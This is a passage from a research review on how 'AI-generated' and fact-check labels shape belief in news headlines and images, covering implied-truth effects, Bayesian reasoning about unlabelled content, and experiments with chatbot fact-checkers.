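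The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, averaged over judgements of accuracy and willingness to share, compared with 9.33 points for the "False" label. Its effect was similar whether headlines were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. The researchers had made AI authorship unrelated to truth in this set, so someone who knew that would have ignored the label. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human-written ones, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. Labelling all of ChatGPT's headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which nearly cancelled that advantage.

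Discernment, the gap between the accuracy ratings of true and false headlines, was 1.32 points among participants who saw no labels. An AI label that lowers both ratings by the same amount does not change this gap. But the "False" label lowered the ratings of false headlines by 0.58 points and had no significant effect on the unlabelled true ones, so it would have widened the gap to about 1.9 points.

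The second experiment, in March 2024, asked why readers marked down AI headlines. About 3,000 Americans and Britons saw ten headlines. Some saw the AI label without an explanation. Others first read one of three definitions:

- a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style;
- a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft;
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

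The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when participants had no definition and by 0.08 when the definition described full automation. It had no significant effect with the two milder definitions. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see a bare "AI-generated" label assume AI did everything. Participants' answers mostly support this. They agreed that the label meant AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale), but tended to disagree that AI had picked the topic (3.29). They probably pictured an article that no person had written, and perhaps one that no person had checked.

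It is reasonable to believe an article less if nobody checked it, but it is a mistake to assume from an AI label that nobody did, because news organisations often use AI for smaller tasks under an editor's supervision. Other findings also suggest that the perceived degree of automation matters. A 2026 study described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* found that people considered "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced" ones. *Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 72 articles, covers how consumers respond to AI systems, mostly algorithms and assistants rather than labelled posts. People responded less favourably to AI than to humans by 0.28 standard deviations when the AI had extensive autonomy, and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 when its autonomy was limited.

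A better definition of the label can help less with the airport picture. If a generator invented the whole scene, readers who take the label to mean "AI did everything" are right, but they still can't tell from it whether the airport flooded.

### Results that conflict

Two experiments do not fit this pattern of a small penalty for true and false items alike. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) found that an AI label made false posts more credible. Between March and May 2024, 433 people in China each read eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. The posts were about food safety and disease prevention, and four were correct and four false. Some posts carried a red line at the top stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The wording resembles a detector's verdict, but the survey software assigned the label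 at random, without using a detector.

On a five-point scale, the label lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points, and the published estimates imply that it raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71. Without labels, readers rated correct posts about 0.84 points more credible than false ones. With labels, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the result is right, the label not only spread doubt but also stopped readers from rating correct posts as more credible than false ones.

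Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made readers see AI as objective, which helped false claims that sounded factual, but also as cold and mechanical, which hurt the explanations in correct posts. They did not measure either impression, and they don't explain why seeming objective would not help correct posts too. The experiment used only two false posts on each topic. The label raised the credibility of those on food safety by about one point for readers with average attitudes to AI, which implies a much smaller rise on disease prevention. The researchers checked whether some posts were more credible than others overall, but the label could still have had an unusual effect on one or two of them. Until someone repeats the experiment with many more posts, it is weak evidence that AI labels generally help misinformation.

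Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that an AI label did not make policy messages less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans stated how much they supported a policy, read an argument about it written by GPT-4o, and stated their support again. The researchers chose four topics on which few people hold firm views: geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and told a third nothing about the author.

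Gallegos and colleagues found that the messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to +1.96, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect. Inattention doesn't explain the small difference, since 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed AI had written the message. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

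In a third experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page that resembled the BBC's news site. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of its range. It also slightly lowered interest in the policy but did not change support for it.

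| Experiment | Items | Author named in the label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Misleading AI images | AI | Less belief in false claims; true claims not tested |
| Altay and Gilardi | True and false headlines | AI | Less belief in both |
| Lin and Zhang | Correct and false science posts | AI, "detected" | Less belief in correct posts, more in false ones |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | "Expert" AI model | No clear change in accuracy ratings or persuasion |
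| Wang and colleagues | News article about a policy | ChatGPT | Lower perceived accuracy, same policy support |

### Testing the explanations

The difference between text and images can't explain the conflict, because four of the five experiments used text (two with accompanying images) and their results still disagree. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that labelled AI images also made people more hesitant to believe true claims. A label may still reduce belief in an image more than in a text, since an image can itself serve as evidence, but none of these experiments tested the same claims in both forms.

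Another possibility is that people judge facts by their source and policy arguments by their reasons. A reader can weigh an argument for paying college athletes without knowing who wrote it, but has little besides the source for judging a headline about a distant event. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point about the logical, evidence-based style of their messages. The British experiment partly tested this idea by having half of the participants read an article that only praised basic income and half read one with arguments on both sides. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about the same amount in both versions, so advocacy alone does not prevent this effect.

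The measured effect of a label depends more on the question researchers ask. Wang and colleagues found that the same label, on the same article, changed answers about accuracy but not about the policy. A person can doubt some figures in an article and still like the proposal. However, everyone in the survey read the article, so nobody knows whether it changed anyone's support for the policy. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to weaken. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues avoids this problem because its messages clearly did persuade people. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that AI labels do little to change opinions about policy.

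The two studies still differ on accuracy, which both measured. Sampling probably doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier results were mixed because researchers relied on volunteers from online panels, but Altay and Gilardi recruited such volunteers and found the same kind of penalty as the British survey. The wording of the label is a more likely explanation, because "Expert AI model" implies that the author is competent and "AI-generated" does not. Gallegos and colleagues may also have missed a small penalty. They planned their sample to detect a three-point difference in policy support, and the accuracy penalty in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment was only about two points.

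A label's effect also depends on whether people see labelled and unlabelled items side by side. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb profiles written by humans. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Altay and Gilardi cite a similar result for headlines, with a penalty of 1.9 points when participants saw only one kind of label and 3.63 points when they saw both. Each participant in the study by Gallegos and colleagues read a single message, with nothing to compare it to. But the British participants also read only one article, so comparison seems to increase the penalty without being necessary for it.

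Familiarity with AI may reduce the penalty for an AI label. Before the article, half of the British sample read a short text explaining that generative AI could produce human-like writing and that news organisations had begun to use it. Wang and colleagues estimate that this text reduced the penalty from about 0.24 points to about 0.08, though they had expected it to increase the penalty. They suggest that the text made AI seem more normal. This fits the finding that milder definitions removed the penalty for headlines. It is also a reason for caution about applying any of these figures now, because the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and in mid-2024 more than half of the British participants who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it.

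Lin and Zhang favour a cultural explanation for their unusual result, noting that public attitudes to AI are more positive in China than in many Western countries. Their data only partly support this. Readers with more negative attitudes to AI gave labelled false posts about food a smaller boost, but it was still 0.69 points, so attitudes affected the size of the boost without reversing it. Testing the cultural explanation would require using the same posts and labels in several countries.

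Studies can also be expected to disagree somewhat when effects vary this much with the setting. In the meta-analysis of consumer responses, the average effect was −0.21 standard deviations, but the predicted range for a comparable new study ran from −1.20 to +0.78. The range for labels on posts could be narrower, since the meta-analysis covers subjects as different as medical algorithms and robots. Still, a label's effect in other settings is hard to predict from one experiment with one wording.

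### What a label about truth achieves

Warnings from human fact-checkers provide a benchmark for AI labels because they address the claim directly. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that such warnings reduce both belief in false content and its spread, by amounts that depend on the label's design and the content. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) report 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans saw true and false news posts, either without labels or with warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and intentions to share them by 24.7%.

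These are relative reductions, so if 40 people in 100 would otherwise believe a headline, a fall of 27.6% leaves 29 who believe it. Even among the participants who distrusted fact-checkers most, the warnings reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

The percentages can't be compared directly with standard deviations or points on a six-point scale. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, but their results differ. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, a "False" label had more than three times the effect of an AI label on headlines, but in Wittenberg and colleagues' October experiment, its advantage over an AI label on misleading images was small and uncertain. One likely reason is that an AI label discredits a picture offered as proof, while a headline makes the same claim whoever wrote it. A "False" label also has the advantage that fact-checkers attach it only to false items,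 so it can help people tell true items from false ones, whereas an accurate AI label also appears on true items.

The benchmark comes from professional fact-checkers, and a machine might not have the same influence. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed, and cites an experiment in which labels from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels from AI did. Machine verdicts can still have a powerful effect. In an experiment reported in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants saw headlines labeled by ChatGPT as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. Their own accuracy ratings followed the labels closely, although the strength of the response varied with their politics.

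Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false instead of only as AI-generated. Platforms can't do this by rewording the notice that a watermark or detector triggers, because neither tool checks whether a claim is true. A person or another system has to check the claim, for example that an airport flooded, before the platform can label it false.

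## How labels change belief in the items left unlabelled

Fact-checkers and detectors miss many of the items that deserve a label, so people often see a fake picture without one. If they know that the platform labels fakes, they may take the missing label as a sign that the picture is real. Psychologists first measured this reaction with news headlines and called it the implied truth effect, a rise in belief in unmarked claims because other claims carry warnings. The implied authenticity effect is the same rise for unmarked images or videos when others are labelled AI-made.

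### Warnings on some of the false headlines

For *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017 to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half true and half fabricated, laid out as Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings. The other saw the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook used at the time, on six of the 12 false headlines. The six varied between participants, so the researchers could compare the same headline with and without a warning.

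On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. The overall rise for headlines without a warning was about a third as large as the fall for those with one. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the discreet warning.

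A second experiment, in February 2019, used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture and measured willingness to share instead of perceived accuracy. The 1,568 participants were social media users who sometimes shared political content, and each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps as well as "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. The table gives the proportion of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

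| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp in use, people became 6.4 percentage points more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this increase, and people became less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps.

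Participants' answers support the explanation that they read a missing stamp as approval. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, although participants had been told in the instructions that unchecked headlines would also be unstamped. In the group that saw both kinds of stamp, 16.0% thought so.

Despite the implied truth effect, the stamps were not harmful overall. Averaged over stamped and unstamped headlines, willingness to share false ones fell from 29.8% to about 21%, while willingness to share true ones rose from 40.9% to 44.5%. The gap therefore widened from 11 points to about 23, and to about 26 when true headlines were stamped too. But this experiment stamped three quarters of the false headlines, and fact-checkers are unlikely to reach more than a small fraction of the falsehoods on a real platform.

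The share of false items that a scheme must label depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a false item by w, and a missing warning raises it by s. If c is the share of false items that carry a warning, average belief in false items falls only when c × w is larger than (1 − c) × s, so c must exceed s / (s + w). Based on the figures for false headlines, this threshold is about 21% in the accuracy experiment and 32% in the sharing experiment. Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could increase both belief in fake news and its spread if fewer than a third of false headlines carry them. They add that the rise for unmarked headlines may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked, which would lower the threshold.

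### What a missing label should tell people

Some of the extra belief in unmarked items is reasonable. If a platform labels fakes and never labels real items by mistake, the items without a label contain a smaller share of fakes than the feed did before. With b as the base rate and c now the share of fakes that carry a label, Bayes' formula gives:

P(fake | no label) = b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + 1 − b)

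If 40 of the 100 pictures on a platform are fake and the platform labels half of the fakes, 20 fakes and 60 real pictures remain unlabelled. The chance that an unlabelled picture is fake therefore drops from 40% to 25%. A person who believes that the platform catches 90% of fakes expects only four unlabelled fakes and puts the chance at about 6%.

The distortion is the gap between the 6% estimate and the correct 25%. The missing label justifies a fall from 40% to 25%, so a person who ignored it and stayed at 40% would be too suspicious by 15 percentage points. The possible distortion is smaller when fakes are rare. At a base rate of 2%, the correct answer with half of the fakes labelled is 1%, while the person who assumes 90% are labelled estimates 0.2%.

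The same reasoning applies to the headline experiments. When "FALSE" stamps covered 12 of the 16 false headlines, four false and 16 true headlines were left unstamped, so an unstamped headline had a 20% chance of being false, down from 50%. A participant who knew all this should have trusted unstamped headlines more. Pennycook and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which a rational person's belief in an unmarked headline rises whatever that person assumes about how often fact-checkers check headlines and how often they make mistakes. People go wrong by overestimating how many headlines are checked, which leads them to trust unmarked ones too much.

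Coverage varies so much that people have little chance of estimating it correctly. In Indicator's test, LinkedIn labelled 67% of AI-generated posts and Instagram 14%. At a base rate of 40%, an unlabelled picture would have an 18% chance of being AI-generated on a platform with LinkedIn's rate and a 36% chance on one with Instagram's. Coverage also changes with time when a label depends on human checking. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 Facebook email as evidence that the "disputed" notice appeared more than three days after fact-checkers had disputed an article. During those days, users could infer almost nothing from the lack of a notice.

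A platform can also label most AI images but miss most of the deceptive ones. Suppose it labels 810 of 900 harmless AI images, whose makers leave the marks in place, but only 20 of 100 deceptive ones, whose makers avoid marks. It has labelled 83% of all AI images, so a user who sees labels everywhere may reasonably think the system is thorough, even though it has labelled only 20% of the images meant to fool them.

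A "no watermark found" result works in the same way, with c as the share of fakes that carry a watermark the tool can detect. Suppose the family member with the airport picture thinks there is a 40% chance it is AI-generated. If half of such fakes come from generators that add the watermark, and the tool can still find it in 90% of those, then c is 45% and the result should lower the estimate to 27%. Someone who assumes that nearly all generators add a detectable mark, and sets c at 95%, would lower the estimate to 3%. If the picture comes from someone who may have chosen a generator without watermarks, c might be only 10%, and the estimate should fall only to 38%.

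None of these calculations covers real photographs with false captions. An AI label never applies to such a photograph, so the absence of a label is no evidence that the caption is true. Chrysidis and colleagues collected images with critical notes on X. If a platform labelled every AI image in that collection, about 72% of the images left unlabelled would be authentic pictures in a misleading context.

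### Experiments with AI labels

In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft, an organisation that worked on online misinformation, raised the concern that labelling only some AI media might create an "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers have since tested the idea with labels they assigned themselves.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 12 Instagram-style posts to 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Six posts contained news photographs of real events. The other six contained AI-made or AI-altered images that fact-checkers at the news agency dpa had examined, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. The two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. For each post, participants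 were asked, "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?"

Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The smaller text under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the similar effects don't show that wording is unimportant. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (margin of error 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images.

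Most of this rise may have been in belief in the real photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in them rose by 0.024, while belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to settle the question. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that labelling half of the AI images improved discernment, because average belief in AI images, labelled and unlabelled together, fell by about 0.04 while belief in the real photographs rose.

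The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of when labels of this kind would backfire. With a direct effect of about 0.09 and the overall rise of 0.019 for unlabelled images, average belief in AI images falls only if labels cover more than about 17% of them. With the smaller estimate for unlabelled AI images, the threshold is about 11%. Instagram's coverage in Indicator's test was 14%, which is between the two thresholds. The sample was young, with an average age of 31, and good at using the internet, so the thresholds may differ for the wider public.

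*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two larger experiments, in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic and lowered people's belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Labelling only some of the content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic, but this finding doesn't show whether people also became more likely to believe what the unlabelled posts claimed.

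Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found only limited evidence of the effect. In their experiments with political images, labels led people to think humans had played a smaller part in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. But the labels did not change how truthful people thought the images were or their intentions to engage with them. A follow-on experiment tested whether seeing labelled AI images made people more likely to attribute later, unlabelled AI images to humans, and the total effect was close to zero.

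Sanderson and colleagues explain this as two reactions that cancelled out. People took the missing label as a sign of authenticity, but the labelled images they had already seen made them more sceptical of images in general. This is plausible, and it would mean that either reaction could be stronger in other settings. The explanation is harder to establish than the net effect, because an experimenter can assign labels at random but not scepticism. The near-zero net effect agrees fairly well with the German experiment, where the rise for unlabelled AI images was small and uncertain. The results differ more for labelled images. Labels made the German participants less likely to believe that the events had happened, but did not affect perceived veracity in the study by Sanderson and colleagues.

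The AI images in the German experiment came from fact-checks, and the photographs showed real events, so a missing label was useful evidence about whether an event had happened. Höltervennhoff and colleagues removed that connection by showing 1,354 people from the United States and the EU news posts that paired AI-generated or human-made images with true or false claims. Each of the four combinations appeared equally often. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. A third group saw labels with errors, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

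The researchers tested whether labels make people think harder about every claim or serve as a shortcut. The results suggest that people used them as a shortcut. Compared with the group without labels, the two groups with labels judged false claims with AI images more accurately, but they more often rejected true claims with AI images and more often believed false claims with human-made images. Their accuracy on true claims with human-made images did not differ.

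Labels modestly raised the probability that a participant correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image, from 82.1% when the image had no label to 84.9% when it had one. But they also slightly reduced people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this ability as sensitivity, a version of discernment that converts the shares of true and false claims accepted into standard-deviation units before subtracting. Sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.41, which, given how cautious the participants were on average, corresponds to a fall in discernment from about 17 percentage points to about 15. The fall was only just statistically significant.

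Here, half of the claims with human-made images were false, as were half of those with AI images, so a missing label gave no information about whether a claim was true. Any extra belief in the false claims with human-made images was therefore a mistake. In the German experiment, only three of the nine unlabelled images were AI-made, compared with six of the original 12, so some extra belief in the unlabelled images was justified. A real feed probably falls between the two designs, with AI images somewhat more likely than photographs to accompany false claims.

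The reason belief in those false claims rose is less clear. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people assumed the platform would label anything false, or that the labels drew their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as misleading captions. If the first explanation were right, belief in true claims with human-made images should have risen too, but no such rise appeared. Distraction fits this result better, because reading less carefully mainly helps claims that careful reading would have exposed, but the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations. The effect also does not appear with every kind of material, since Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from AI labels on headlines.

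People who saw labelling errors rejected fewer false claims with AI images than people who saw only correct labels, but also accepted more true ones. One would expect both results simply because fewer of the AI images had labels, so they don't show that an unlabelled fake became more credible than it would have been on a platform without labels. Accuracy on posts with human-made images did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the averages include both wrongly labelled and unlabelled images, which could hide an effect of the wrong labels.

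Participants were poor at noticing the errors. Among those who saw only correct labels, 67.3% thought that some AI images were unlabelled, compared with 72% of those who saw a faulty system. In the same two groups, 48.9% and 52.8% respectively thought that some human-made images were labelled as AI. The questions may have prompted these suspicions. Still, many people who said that the system missed AI images had relied on its labels a few minutes earlier, so a general awareness of gaps doesn't seem to prevent reliance.

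### Which unlabelled items gain

Whether a rise in belief does harm depends on which items receive it.

| Experiment | What people judged | Unlabelled real images | Unlabelled AI images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Whether the event happened | Small rise | Smaller rise, not statistically significant |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Whether a human made the image | – | Close to zero |
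| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Whether the claim was true | More belief in false claims, no change for true ones | Not separated from labelled ones |

Increased belief in unlabelled photographs is a benefit when the photographs are real and their captions are honest. Pfänder and Altay found that people tend to be too suspicious of true news, and participants in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues also leaned towards answering "false". A labelling scheme that reassured people about real pictures would correct part of that excess doubt.

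A rise in belief in unlabelled AI fakes would clearly be harmful, but the evidence that labels cause one is weak. The two experiments that measured belief in these images separately found effects that were close to zero or too uncertain to distinguish from it. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that a small rise could still be important on a large platform, because so many fakes there have no label.

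Real images with false captions are the most worrying group. Only one of these experiments tested them separately, and it found that they gained credibility. Better AI detection would not lead a platform to label them, because the images are real. Suppose the family member with the airport picture had instead received the genuine photograph from ten years ago. The platform would be right to leave it unlabelled, and a person used to seeing AI labels might then be more likely to believe that the airport flooded this week.

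### Remedies

Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labelling as much AI-generated content as possible. Wider coverage leaves fewer fakes unlabelled, which gives people better reason to trust unlabelled images. In the example with 40 fakes in 100 pictures, raising coverage from 50% to 90% cuts the unlabelled fakes from 20 to four, and the person who assumed 90% coverage is now right. But platforms can most easily extend coverage to images whose makers don't mind a label. If they label more of these without catching more deceptive images, people may trust unlabelled images more although just as many deceptive ones remain unlabelled. A platform that extends coverage by lowering a detector's threshold will also wrongly label more real photographs.

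Another remedy is to mark real items as well as fakes, as the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines. If a share v of real items carries a mark of authenticity, the formula becomes:

P(fake | no mark) = b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − v))

When v equals c, the chance that an unmarked item is fake returns to b, its level before the scheme began. Pennycook and colleagues met this condition by stamping three quarters of the true headlines and three quarters of the false ones. Photographs are far from meeting it, since few cameras attach provenance data and much of that data is lost when people repost files. With b at 40%, c at 50% and v at only 5%, an unmarked picture has a 26% chance of being fake, compared with 25% without any authenticity marks.

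Very wide use of such marks would create a different problem. If 90% of real pictures had one and platforms still labelled only half of the fakes, an unmarked picture would have a 77% chance of being fake. People would then have good reason to doubt a genuine photograph from someone with an old phone. The headline experiment found a mild version of this problem. Willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2% once other true headlines had stamps. Half of the unstamped headlines were false in that condition, the same as without stamps, so the fall went beyond what the missing stamp justified. People may have preferred to share visibly approved headlines because doing so would protect their reputation.

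The marks would also have to show clearly what somebody had verified. A "TRUE" stamp means that somebody checked a claim and found it true. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose a "Human-made" label, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues praise YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice, which appears when provenance data confirms it. Both describe only how an image or video was made. On the ten-year-old photograph of a flood, either label would be accurate, but it could make the false caption more convincing. None of the four studies of AI labels tested such a mark.

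People may also overlook a photo credit, an ordinary sign of authenticity. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs were credited, and some of the AI images were labelled. Many participants later thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and the credits and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Participants who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real.

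Platforms could also mark unlabelled items as "not checked". This would correct the misreading that Pennycook and colleagues found, where 38.3% of participants took unstamped headlines for verified ones. Those participants had read an explanation of the stamps at the start, so a notice on a help page is unlikely to be enough. A mark on each item would be harder to miss, but none of these experiments tested one. Because it would appear on most posts, people might stop noticing it or begin to distrust everything that carries it.

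For automated systems, "not checked" would often be untrue, because a platform that scans every upload has checked an unlabelled picture and found nothing. Users need to know how much that clean result is worth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on how people judge posts when a system states its own risk of error. Watermark tools have room for such a statement, because their users have asked a question and are waiting for the answer. "No watermark found; many AI images don't carry one" would give the family member reason to keep some doubt about the airport picture. Stating what share of AI images the tool can recognise would help them judge how much doubt to keep.

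## What people do when the AI's verdict is wrong or undecided

Some researchers have shown people verdicts from real systems, including wrong ones, rather than writing the labels themselves. Two studies used chatbots to judge whether news headlines were true, and another used a detector to estimate whether videos were deepfakes.

### ChatGPT's answers about 40 headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested ChatGPT with 2,159 Americans. In January 2023 they asked the chatbot, then based on GPT-3.5, whether each of 40 real political headlines was likely to be true. They saved the answers as screenshots and classed them as "true", "false" or "unsure".

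| Headlines | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT therefore called 90% of the false headlines false but only 15% of the true ones true.

Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In both cases, one group saw only the headlines, another also saw ChatGPT's answers, and a third could reveal each answer by pressing a button. The researchers ran these groups in March 2023. A year later, at reviewers' request, they added a group that saw fact checks written by people.

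ChatGPT's answers did not improve discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see the answers than among people who saw only headlines, with a margin of error from −10.0 to +0.9. It was 0.3 points lower among people who could click a button to see the answers. The human fact checks raised discernment by 18 points.

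The human and ChatGPT fact-checks differed in quality, so this comparison doesn't show that people trust human fact-checkers more than machines. The human checks were right about all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on 21. The human checks also began with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True" and commented on the publisher's reliability. In addition, the researchers didn't tell participants that people had written the human checks.

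The human checks helped almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines, which rose by 15.6 points. Belief in false headlines barely changed. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had few chances to produce the same benefit.

DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when it was unsure about them. The first figure comes from four headlines and the second from two, so either could reflect something peculiar to those stories.

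In the paper's regression estimates, which adjust for age and education, wrong verdicts on true headlines account for 2.4 points of the overall 4.5-point drop, but small rises in belief in the other true headlines offset 1.5 of these. The two unsure verdicts on false headlines add 1.0. The remaining 2.6 points come from the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false, because belief in them was about three points higher than without its answers. That rise was not significant in the main analysis and may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the correct "false" verdicts lowered belief, which is at least as surprising as the effect of the wrong verdicts.

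### People who chose to see an answer

In the groups with the button, people were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false when they had revealed its answer than when they had not. This is easy to misread as evidence that a correct "false" verdict makes people believe a headline.

The researchers assigned the button at random, but participants chose when to press it. About half revealed nearly every answer, 37 of 40 on average, while the rest revealed seven or eight. If people who reveal everything believed 50% of false headlines whatever ChatGPT told them, and people who reveal nothing believed 20%, the data would show a 30-point gap even though the answers had no effect. A similar gap can appear within one person's judgments if they mainly check headlines that already seem plausible to them.

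Random assignment gives a better estimate. Everyone in the group without a choice saw the same answers, and their belief in these headlines was only about three points higher than among people who saw none. Most of the 29-point gap therefore probably reflects who pressed the button and when. Still, many people saw a correct "false" verdict and went on believing the headline.

When ChatGPT called true headlines false, belief in them was 16.6 points lower among people who chose to see its answer. This difference is not a causal estimate either, but it is more convincing because people generally believed more of the headlines they checked. If that was also true here, the difference understates the harm. Belief also fell by 12.75 points in the group that had no choice about seeing the answer, which suggests that the wrong verdicts did lower belief.

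### Chatbots that search the web

This experiment used a version of ChatGPT that is long out of date. DeVerna acknowledged this in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* and said results might vary with other models or in more interactive settings.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments that tested such a setting with a total of 705 Americans. Each participant rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a live chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT 5.1 and could search the web. They began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cited sources. Participants could ask as many follow-up questions as they wanted.

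The researchers gave one chatbot a left-leaning persona and left-leaning news sources, and the other a right-leaning persona and right-leaning sources. The left-leaning chatbot was correct on 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones, depending on the experiment. The right-leaning chatbot was correct on 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment (412 people) | Change in trust, second experiment (293 people) |
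|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction for both kinds of headline, but wrong verdicts also had large effects. One point is a quarter of the scale, for example the step from "completely trust" to the next level down.

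Participants partly resisted wrong "True" verdicts but not wrong "False" ones. In the first experiment, a "True" verdict raised trust in false headlines only about half as much as in true ones, although false headlines started with less trust and had more room to rise. The false headlines may have seemed implausible, or the chatbot's evidence may have been weak. A wrong "False" verdict lowered trust in true headlines by 0.96 points, more than the 0.78 points that false headlines lost after a correct one, possibly because true headlines started with more trust and had further to fall.

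The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, but He and colleagues describe the difference as negligible. The effect was clearer when true headlines were politically distant from the participant: correct verdicts raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed distant than if it seemed only moderately distant. False headlines did not show this pattern.

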